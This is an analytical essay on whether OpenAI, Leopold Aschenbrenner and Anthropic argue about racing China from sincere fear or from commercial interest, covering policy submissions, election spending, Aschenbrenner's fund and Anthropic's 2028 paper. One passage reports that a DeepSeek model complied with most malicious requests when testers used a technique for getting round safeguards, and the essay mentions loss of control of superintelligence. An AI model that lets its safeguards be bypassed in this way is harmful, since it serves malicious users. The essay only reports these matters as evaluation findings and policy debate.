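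The government's request for comments also encouraged this language. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the request followed from an executive order on removing barriers to "American Leadership" in AI. OpenAI put the order's sentence about sustaining America's global dominance at the top of its submission. Companies usually adopt a government's vocabulary when they write to it, whether or not they share its views.

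OpenAI's tone was nevertheless unusual. In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz accused the company of going "full jingoism in the first paragraph". He called Anthropic's suggestions a "least you can do" agenda with many thoughtful details, but complained that they sidelined existential risk. OpenAI's thin evidence was less unusual. Its submission cites no source for the claim that there is "little doubt" Chinese developers will enjoy unfettered access to copyrighted data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. The study did not examine claims about China.

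### Election money

People at the frontier labs have also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to back politicians who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to fight policies that it thinks would help China to dominate AI. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. He attended the inauguration and appeared with the president the next day to announce Stargate, according to The Information, though he has since gone back to raising money for Democrats.

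In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a group on the opposing side, Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. The group also favours export controls on advanced chips, so both sides express concern about China but take opposite positions on regulation. Such spending is poor evidence that a donor sincerely fears China, because a donor who wanted only profit would also pay for a friendlier Congress. Anthropic's support for candidates who would regulate it is harder to explain by profit alone, although a company with a reputation for safety might expect to cope with regulation better than its competitors.

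### What a sincere company would ask for

Most of the requests in OpenAI's submission are not evidence of whether the company is concerned about China, because a company with no such concern would want the same things. If OpenAI's leaders believe the submission's claims that China could overtake the United States and that whoever builds AGI first will shape the world, they would want most of what they asked for, including more electricity, chips and data, fewer delays, and a government that uses the best AI available. They would also have a good reason to ask for things that help OpenAI in particular, since they think it important that OpenAI succeeds.

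OpenAI's more revealing requests are those that a company worried about China might have left out or worded differently. The clearest case is its request for a voluntary federal scheme and protection from state rules on "frontier model security", with California's SB 1047 given as an example. Fifty different sets of state rules could plausibly slow American companies down, but one mandatory federal standard would solve that problem. SB 1047 would also have required developers to guard their models against theft, which a company that mainly feared China obtaining American AI should have wanted to keep. OpenAI was just as relaxed about controls on exporting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which its submission introduces with the words "if any".

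The copyright request also seems more commercial than strategic. OpenAI argues that Chinese companies will train on copyrighted material regardless of American law, but American companies could train on much of it too if they paid. Opponents in the creative industries pointed out in an open letter, which Andrews describes, that companies like OpenAI and Google have the resources to license it. OpenAI already pays some publishers. The best reply is that nobody could negotiate with every copyright holder on the internet, and that the delay would matter even if the cost did not. That would justify a quick way of paying, such as a compulsory licence with a fixed fee, at least as well as it justifies free use.

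Some of OpenAI's wording on government purchases looks tailored to the company and a few competitors. Federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, and OpenAI proposed a faster route for suppliers that meet certain criteria. One possible criterion was having their own ("first-party") model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. This would exclude smaller suppliers that build on other companies' models, though a high score on a test of general knowledge doesn't show whether a product will protect government data. OpenAI won a defence contract three months after making the proposal.

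The evidence from export policy is more mixed. OpenAI wanted to keep the controls on China and suggested extending them to more kinds of chips and the components used to make them. These requests fit its stated fear well, though they would also hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI also wanted to remove the Biden administration's caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy, which were meant partly to stop chips reaching China through third countries. It proposed security conditions for those countries, so it did not ignore the risk. But it described the policy in terms of "total" and "serviceable" addressable markets, which companies use to tell investors how much they could sell.

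Fear of losing the race and business interest are hardest to separate in OpenAI's proposals on energy. China is building power stations much faster than the United States, and AI needs a great deal of electricity, so anyone worried about losing the race might propose a target like 100 gigawatts a year. The tax credits for AI data centres proposed in the October letter are harder to attribute to that worry. OpenAI and its partners had already committed to building the Stargate sites, so the credits would mostly have made those sites cheaper to build.

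## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and his investment fund

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay arguing for beating China in AI and announced a new investment firm at the same time. The firm invests in companies that profit from rapid AI progress, so some of his former colleagues suspect that the essay was a sales pitch. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune for a 2025 profile that people who are very worried about existential risk "basically think he sold out". But Aschenbrenner had published much of the argument more than a year before the firm existed.

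### What he wrote before OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and did economic research at Oxford. In 2022 he worked for the Future Fund, a charitable foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried that collapsed along with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. In spring 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote several posts about AI on his blog, For Our Posterity.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (29 March 2023), Aschenbrenner complained that very few people were working on alignment. He estimated that there were about 300, compared with at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers, and counted about seven on the OpenAI team responsible for aligning superhuman systems. He thought the problem was solvable and wanted billion-dollar projects to solve it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over the next 20 years, and mentioned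 China only in passing.

A week later, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (2023), the first of his two main points was that "the United States must beat China on AI". Cowen, an economist, had dismissed fears about AI risk. Aschenbrenner praised the export controls on chips, argued that a six-month pause would achieve little, and rejected a lasting international halt. During the Cold War, he reasoned, the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would gain little, but if everyone stopped developing AI, a country that cheated could overtake all the others. He used this argument again in 2024, partly word for word.

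In *Want to win the AGI race?*, another post from this period, Aschenbrenner used China as a reason to spend more on safety. He argued that the public would never let a company release a system with, say, a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so a country that neglected alignment might build AGI and be unable to use it.

Aschenbrenner still believed that the United States had to win, but some of his other views changed over the next year. In March 2023 he described himself as more uncertain than most of his circle about when AGI would arrive, and he leaned towards AI automating about 90 per cent of research rather than all of it. By June 2024 he thought AGI might well arrive by 2027. In 2023 he wanted labs to regulate themselves under independent monitors, without relying on a "dysfunctional government", but by 2024 he expected the government to take charge. He also became more worried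 that the American lead would disappear.

### The dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, when the company had just set it up to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account of his firing in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign powers from stealing its model weights or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to members of the board. Management was unhappy, and HR gave him a formal warning and told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers after removing sensitive details,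 which was normal practice at the time. He also said the company told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed many of his other claims, according to Fortune. The company didn't deny that he had raised those concerns, including with the board. A former colleague remembered him speaking at a company meeting about themes he later published. So although most of the account of his dismissal comes from Aschenbrenner himself, there is good evidence that he warned about foreign espionage while he worked at OpenAI, when doing so had no obvious benefit for him.

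When Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, he gave up shares worth close to $1 million by refusing to sign an agreement that, as Patel described it, would have restricted what he could say about the company. This was a real sacrifice for a 22-year-old with little savings, though it shows more about his wish to speak freely than about whether he was right about China. Refusing also left him free to publish the essay that helped him raise far more money for his investment fund.

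Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues wondered whether he had been planning the fund while still at OpenAI, because it appeared only two months after he left. They gave Fortune no other evidence.

### The essay's argument for an American lead

"Situational Awareness" discusses the contest with China mostly in one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. The chapter builds on Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI will automate AI research and compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. He expects superintelligence to then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and the Iraqis lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years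 in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner argued that China could outbuild the United States and steal what it could not invent, although many people in 2024 thought it too far behind to matter. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Its domestic chips cost perhaps two or three times as much for the same performance, which he thought a determined government could afford. American labs had better algorithms, and he estimated that within a few years this advantage might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought the labs' security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms, or copy the weights of a finished AGI and use it for AI research.

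He therefore wanted the labs to secure their secrets, because he expected them to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the largest computing clusters built in the United States rather than in "dictatorships that offer easy money", and he wrote that American labs had a duty to work with the military and intelligence agencies. He thought the government would eventually have to run the whole effort. In *The Project* he predicted a government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028 and called the idea that Washington would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence "an insane proposition".

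Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it would have time for safety work. He argued that a country two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous period for fear of being overtaken, while one two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Once its victory was certain, the United States would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thought a treaty before that point "fanciful".

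According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner believes that a close race almost certainly ends badly and that a secure national project is the only way to avoid one. Aschenbrenner's essay does not argue for racing at any cost, and Mowshowitz wrote, in a passage quoted in *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, that Aschenbrenner had confirmed this to him. Some politicians may still have read the essay as such an argument.

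### Objections to the plan

The plan works only if the lead is large. Messinger points out that if the comfortable lead disappears, Aschenbrenner's own reasoning gives the United States strong reasons to hurry, which produces the close race he fears. The lead may already be too small, since DeepSeek reportedly lags by 12 to 18 months, less than the two years Aschenbrenner considered healthy.

Bensinger doubts that researchers can solve alignment in the time a lead would give them. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* adds that Aschenbrenner's plan has no fallback if they can't. Aschenbrenner could answer that a halt also has no fallback if the United States and China fail to agree.

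Other readers also worried that the essay would help to start a race. In *Former OpenAI Superalignment Researcher*, an online discussion of the essay, a critic compares Aschenbrenner to a man who sells maps showing a town that does not exist, but that will exist if enough buyers travel there expecting to trade. This is plausible, but the essay was hardly the only thing encouraging a race. American officials had restricted China's access to chips almost two years earlier, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build better models.

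A critic in Lawfare disputed Aschenbrenner's timetable, citing surveys in which AI researchers expected the automation of work like theirs to be decades away. The critic argued that even one extra decade would leave time for safety research and diplomacy, making desperate measures unnecessary. Later evidence has weakened this objection. Xiao Jing (晓静, 2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase.

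Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply from July 2024, accepts his main premises about the growth of AI but disputes that a government project has to follow. Two years later, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found his forecasts with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security, but Dubach observes that it has loosened export controls and approved commercial deals. The government now uses the language of a race but has not taken the precautions that Aschenbrenner thought would make one survivable.

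### How he announced the firm

Aschenbrenner was open about the firm. Patel's interview with him came out on the same day as the essay, and Patel began it by saying that Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm and naming its four main backers: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Later that month, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. In September, his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) listed the same backers.

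In the introduction to the essay itself, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), Aschenbrenner mentions that he used to work at OpenAI but not that he was starting a firm to invest in what he was predicting. According to Fortune, policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed the essay around. Those who hadn't seen the publicity could easily have missed his financial interest.

Aschenbrenner had arranged to profit from his essay's forecast before he published it, but it is not clear when he first took investors' money. Patel spoke of "anchor investments" in June 2024, which could mean either promises or payments. Fortune dates the fund's launch to the essay's release, but *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates it to November 2024 and puts the fund's starting size at just over $100 million. Probably the backers committed by June and the fund began investing in November.

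Aschenbrenner gave Patel two reasons for starting an investment firm when he believed that AGI was only a few years away. First, he said an investor could perhaps make a hundred times the original stake if the market suddenly recognised what was coming, and that capital would matter a great deal in the years after AGI. Second, the firm would be independent. He said most people who understood AI worked at labs and could not speak freely, whereas his firm could be a "brain trust" that advised important people and spoke in public. He also repeated a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him, because his investments would gain value if AGI came and his intelligence lost its value, and he would still be young and clever if it did not come.

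The type of firm Aschenbrenner was starting changed or was unclear at first. *Caruso's Quick takes* quotes a report by The Information that the firm would back startups, but it became a hedge fund that mainly traded public stocks. One of its investors told Fortune that Aschenbrenner chose a hedge fund because AGI would affect the whole economy, and only the largest and most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of that.

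### The policies and the holdings

The fund bought into almost every part of the supply chain the essay described. In early 2025 it disclosed Intel options worth about $459 million. It also bought a stake in Anthropic, which became known later. By that summer it held shares in Intel, the chip company Broadcom, the power producer Vistra and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner with sites useful for AI. A year after the first Intel disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it had also invested in the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the Bitcoin miner Cipher Mining. The holdings in the November 2026 letter included Anthropic, Bloom, the memory makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, and Fluidstack, which provides computing power.

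The fund bought these investments after Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, and it did not own them all at once. The table shows how each policy would probably affect them.

| Policy in the essay | Holdings likely to gain | Holdings that might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Build the biggest computing clusters, and power for them, in the United States | Vistra, Bloom Energy, Core Scientific, CoreWeave, Cipher Mining, Fluidstack, and the chip and memory makers | None obvious |
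| Keep chips from China | Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs | Intel, Broadcom and the memory makers, if controls cost them Chinese customers |
| Secure the labs against spies | Anthropic, if rivals can no longer steal its methods | Anthropic in the short term, because security costs money and slows research |
| Have labs work with the military and intelligence agencies | Anthropic | None obvious |
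| Run AGI development as a government project | Suppliers of chips, memory, power and data centres | Anthropic, if the state took control of it or limited its profits |
| Use part of the lead for safety | Few | Most of them, if labs bought less equipment. Fewer, if they used the same equipment for alignment research |

The fund would have gained most from the construction programme. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought in the essay that electricity limited data centres more than investment did, and that the United States could overcome this limit with natural gas. Bloom's fuel cells mostly run on natural gas. A government project could have been lucrative for suppliers too. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that such a project could reach, by the end of 2027, a scale of training that Epoch had previously examined for 2030.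 Its yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than NASA's was during the Apollo programme.

This overlap is not strong evidence that Aschenbrenner shaped the policies to suit the fund, because anyone who believed his forecast would expect demand for chips and electricity to soar and would buy shares in the companies that supply them. Policies that could hurt the holdings are better evidence of his motives. He predicted that the government would take over AI companies, and he suggested stopping for six months when progress was fastest. A writer who only wanted to make those companies attractive to investors had no reason to do either. Predicting a takeover was less costly to him in 2024, however, when he owned no known stake in a lab and planned to invest largely in public companies. He told Patel that an investor had to "get it right on nationalization", so he had thought about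 how it would affect the fund.

Aschenbrenner's clearest conflict of interest involves Anthropic. His fund has a stake in the company, which for a long time was hard for outsiders to see. The fund's filings to American regulators cover only its purchases of shares and options listed in the United States, and omit private companies, foreign shares and bets that prices will fall. Fortune's profile described it as investing in public companies instead of private startups, although the fund had bought into Anthropic months earlier. A spokesperson for the fund also told Fortune in 2025 that Aschenbrenner was engaged to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Readers ought to know about both the stake and the engagement when he recommends policies that would help Anthropic.

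An enforced international halt would hurt the fund more than any policy in the table, because it would reduce demand for new chips, memory and data centres and probably lower Anthropic's value. Aschenbrenner's financial interest is therefore more directly relevant to his dispute with halt advocates than to his views about China.

### Gains, collapse and the letter of November 2026

The fund did well at first, returning 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025 and growing to over $1.5 billion. By the start of 2026 it had more than $4 billion, according to Faisal, and by June about ten times that. ifeng's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) puts its peak at about $40 billion.

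In 2024 Aschenbrenner told Patel that "not blowing up is task number one and two". The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had borrowed to buy AI shares, which multiplied its losses when prices fell. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) reports that it lost roughly $30 billion that month, and the fund itself put the loss at 67 per cent. These figures imply that it had about $45 billion at the start of July, somewhat more than ifeng's estimate. To survive, it sold most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel.

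Reports conflict about what happened to the Anthropic stake. Dina reported in an August headline, based on a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, that the fund had sold it at a 20 per cent discount. On 29 July the fund did offer Anthropic shares at that discount to a few firms that already owned some, and gave them 12 hours to decide. It could not hold an open auction because Anthropic has to approve transfers of its shares. But in November the fund told its investors that Anthropic was still its largest private holding, bought in early 2025 and up about 14.8 times, according to ifeng. The fund therefore cannot have sold the whole stake in July unless it later bought back in. A partial sale would fit both reports, and one of the people approached said the fund had offered him "a piece" of the stake. It remains unclear how much the fund sold, if anything.

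The November figures come from a 167-page letter that Aschenbrenner sent to investors on the 24th. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to the end of September. Together, these figures imply that it more than quintupled its investors' money in the first half. Someone who invested at the end of June had lost about two thirds of their money by the end of September, despite the fund's gain for the year. The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended its bets against companies and is looking for an experienced chief risk officer.

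Aschenbrenner's forecasts became bolder after the loss. He expects 2027 to bring roughly as much progress as three ordinary years, and "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He also predicts that Claude will do half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November, though he admits that he assumed the curve behind this prediction rather than fitting it to data. By the end of 2027 he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of over $1 trillion. Anthropic's annual revenue had reached $81 billion by October 2026. If other investors believed these forecasts, they would raise the value of the fund's largest private holding, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The forecasts could also persuade the fund's worried investors to stay.

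The predictions that made news were about AI research, revenue and share prices, not China. It would be revealing if Aschenbrenner warned governments about China and left it out when writing to investors, but press summaries of such a long letter cannot establish that he did. He would also have less reason to discuss China with investors, since they want to know which shares will rise.

### Did he write it for the money?

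In April 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote that America must beat China. That was 14 months before his essay and about 19 months before his fund apparently began investing, so the dates do not fit the claim that he invented his fear of China to sell the fund. He also raised concerns about Chinese espionage while working at OpenAI.

Selection explains more, since the people with money and expertise seem to have chosen Aschenbrenner partly because he already held these views. Friedman reportedly contacted him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts. Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who commented on a draft of the reply to Cowen, later became the fund's director of research. Their support made Aschenbrenner more prominent but no more likely to be right, and there was no comparable fund for someone who had argued just as well that the United States should seek a treaty.

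Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. His timelines shortened between March 2023 and June 2024, which suited his financial interest in the AGI fund he was about to start. He told Patel that AGI became concrete to him in 2023 because he could see how labs would build it. That is plausible, since he was working at a lab, and many people with no fund also came to expect AGI sooner. His financial interest may also have begun before the fund. In a footnote to the reply to Cowen, he wrote that many people he knew had bought Nvidia shares when they were far cheaper, but he did not say whether he had.

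Another former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner either no longer considered existential risk a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". A third possibility is that he finds the risk frightening and also expects AI companies to make a lot of money, which is consistent with putting the risk at about 5 per cent, as he did in 2023. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that Aschenbrenner was using it to gain credibility and influence. That may be true, but Douglas's employer benefits from investors who think like Aschenbrenner.

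The fund is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts about AI progress. According to its spokesperson, he had almost all of his net worth in it in 2025. He has kept betting on rapid progress after a loss that could have deterred a less convinced investor, though much of the money at risk belongs to other people.

The fund is much weaker evidence about China, because almost none of its bets depend on whether racing is wise. SK Hynix profits when labs buy more memory, whether they buy it to beat China or to serve more customers. If Bensinger is right that the winner of the race will lose control of what it builds, the fund could make money until that happens. Even its best-known trade involving China was a bet on demand for American technology. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused AI shares to fall sharply in January 2025, the fund bought, because Aschenbrenner and Shulman thought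 other investors had overreacted.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, worries more about the essay's effects than about Aschenbrenner's motives. He told Fortune that people in Washington who want to speed up AI at any cost would use it "even if Leopold doesn't believe that". Such people had influence with the administration when he spoke, and the looser export controls that Dubach describes suggest that his worry was justified.

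A better test of how the fund affects Aschenbrenner's judgement may come soon. In 2023 he opposed a pause but wrote that one might be justified later, at a critical moment when researchers had credible evidence of imminent catastrophe. In 2024 he suggested delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He now expects AI to do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, so by his forecast that moment is about a year away. A pause then would cost him and his investors a lot of money.

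## Anthropic's argument that democracies must lead

Anthropic, in which Aschenbrenner's fund bought a stake, makes much the same case about China as his essay did. Dario Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies must reach powerful AI before the Chinese government does, and that a comfortable lead would give them time to build it carefully. His conflict of interest is more direct than Aschenbrenner's because his own company would be among the leaders. But there is also more evidence of what he is willing to give up for his argument. Anthropic has turned away Chinese customers and attacked the White House's decision to allow chip sales, but it has also taken money from Gulf monarchies, and one of his private memos about that money has leaked.

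### From the entente to the 2028 paper

Amodei described the entente strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. Transformer notes that he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a think tank that has long advised the US military. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies first gains a lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, building larger models quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition then uses AI to become militarily superior, and shares AI's benefits with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, its opponents become isolated, until they are better off giving up competing and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped that this might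 lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed.

In January 2025, Amodei called for stronger controls on chip exports in an article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. DeepSeek then released its R1 model, and some people took its success as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had only come close to American models 7 to 10 months older, though at a much lower cost, according to *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* reproduces his prediction that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.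 If China could get them, it might put more of its talent and industry into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage", as 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him. In a footnote, he said he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

A year later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the groups he most feared would use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies came second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth, which he admitted was awkward for him to say. He wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI but never to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Weeks later, Anthropic was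 in a dispute with the Department of War over limits of this kind.

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper released on 14 May. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by 2028 and describes two possible outcomes. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster, and its government automates repression that used to require human enforcers.

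Computing power makes the difference between the two scenarios. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that Chinese labs keep up anyway by smuggling chips, using chips in foreign data centres, and practising "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Anthropic asks the US government to do three things:

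- close the loopholes in the controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and spend more on enforcement;
- punish large-scale distillation by Chinese labs, perhaps with a law that makes clear it is illegal, and help American labs to detect it;
- promote American AI abroad, as the Trump administration already does.

Unlike OpenAI's 2025 submission, the paper contains no request for relief from state laws or copyright. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but elsewhere in the paper calls the contest "in large part a race for compute".

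It is unclear how far the United States already was from the first scenario. Anthropic wrote that American models were probably at least several months ahead. DeepSeek's founder said that month that his company was 12 to 18 months behind. If he was right, the United States already had the lead over DeepSeek that Anthropic wanted, though it might not have kept it.

### Whether a lead buys time

Amodei bases his safety argument on the belief that nobody can stop AI development. He argues that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. But he thinks that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully while still finishing first. Anthropic adds that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without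 proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about who could keep control of superintelligence, and loss of control is the danger that most worries halt advocates.

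A national lead does not by itself give any one company time to be careful. Suppose Chinese labs are 18 months behind Anthropic and its nearest American rival is two months behind. If Anthropic alone stops for six months to work on safety, it will still be a year ahead of China, but four months behind its rival. It can use its lead over China only if its American competitors slow down too. Amodei recognises this, and wants a common legal framework for competition between companies in democracies. But he writes that American policymakers have largely rejected both export controls and "judicious regulation". California and New York have passed laws, with Anthropic's support, that make large developers disclose their safety practices, but developers can comply without slowing down.

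The 2028 paper is also less clear than Amodei's essay about using the lead to slow down. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which could not happen if American labs were slowing down, unless Chinese labs were slowing down even more. Anthropic mentions "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and better prospects for safety talks with China, but does not say when anyone should slow down or by how much. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, suggested a six-month stop at a critical moment.

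### What Anthropic stands to gain

In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* attributed the 2028 paper to commercial motives. It wrote that Anthropic wanted to look superior, weaken its competitors and get government help with foreign sales. Its reporters cited an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. They also found Anthropic advertising for geopolitical analysts to brief government officials, with salaries of up to $295,000.

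The gains the newspaper describes are real, though it is not neutral and explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic charges premium prices, so rivals that are almost as good and far cheaper are a serious threat, and tighter controls would hold them back. Limits on distillation would stop them from copying what Anthropic spent heavily to develop. Promoting American AI abroad would bring Anthropic customers.

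The controls might also improve Anthropic's access to chips, since American companies might buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China. Anthropic does not give this as a reason. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, described the race to the frontier as a matter of "power, talent, and chips". He said this was partly why Anthropic emphasises both export controls and easier permits for American data centres. A company would want both policies whether it was worried about China or wanted cheaper computing power.

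Anthropic's position on distillation is also open to a charge of double standards. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. Still, Anthropic could be hypocritical about copying and right about how Chinese labs keep up.

### What the argument has cost

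Anthropic has given up some revenue because of its position on China. Its terms already barred people in China from using its models, but Chinese companies could get around this through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route to any company more than 50 per cent owned by companies from China or other barred countries. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that an Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and admitted that competitors would probably gain some of the business.

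In February 2026 Anthropic cited the ban as proof that it defended America's lead "even when it is against the company's short-term interest", and now put the lost revenue at "several hundred million dollars". Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay. But the sum was small beside the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in 2025, and the ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic said in its own notice that Chinese-controlled customers could use distillation to advance their own models and compete with American companies, so a company that cared only about its long-term profits might have made the same choice.

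Amodei has also publicly opposed Nvidia, an important business partner, over chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Semafor (2026) pointed out that Nvidia was a major investor in Anthropic. In his 2026 essay, Amodei also ridiculed David Sacks's definition of victory, which was that America wins by spreading its "tech stack" around the world.

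Anthropic therefore kept making its argument after the government had turned against it. Calling for chip controls, which had meant agreeing with the White House under Biden, meant criticising the president's policy under Trump. A company that used China only to win favour would probably have changed the subject, or argued like Nvidia that selling chips was the way to win. It is harder to say how much this persistence hurt Anthropic. To encourage other companies, Amodei wrote that many people had warned him that speaking up could lead to unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. This suggests that, at least until January 2026, speaking up had not hurt Anthropic much with investors.

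### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's choice of investors is harder to reconcile with its opposition to autocracy. The Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in 2025. In February 2026 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led a $30 billion round, according to EnterpriseAM. MGX invested again in a $65 billion round on 28 May, two weeks after Anthropic published its warning about authoritarian AI. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs MGX, which also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

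The Emirates ban political parties and severely restrict speech. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) notes that journalists and researchers have linked Tahnoon to the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic declined to comment for the article.

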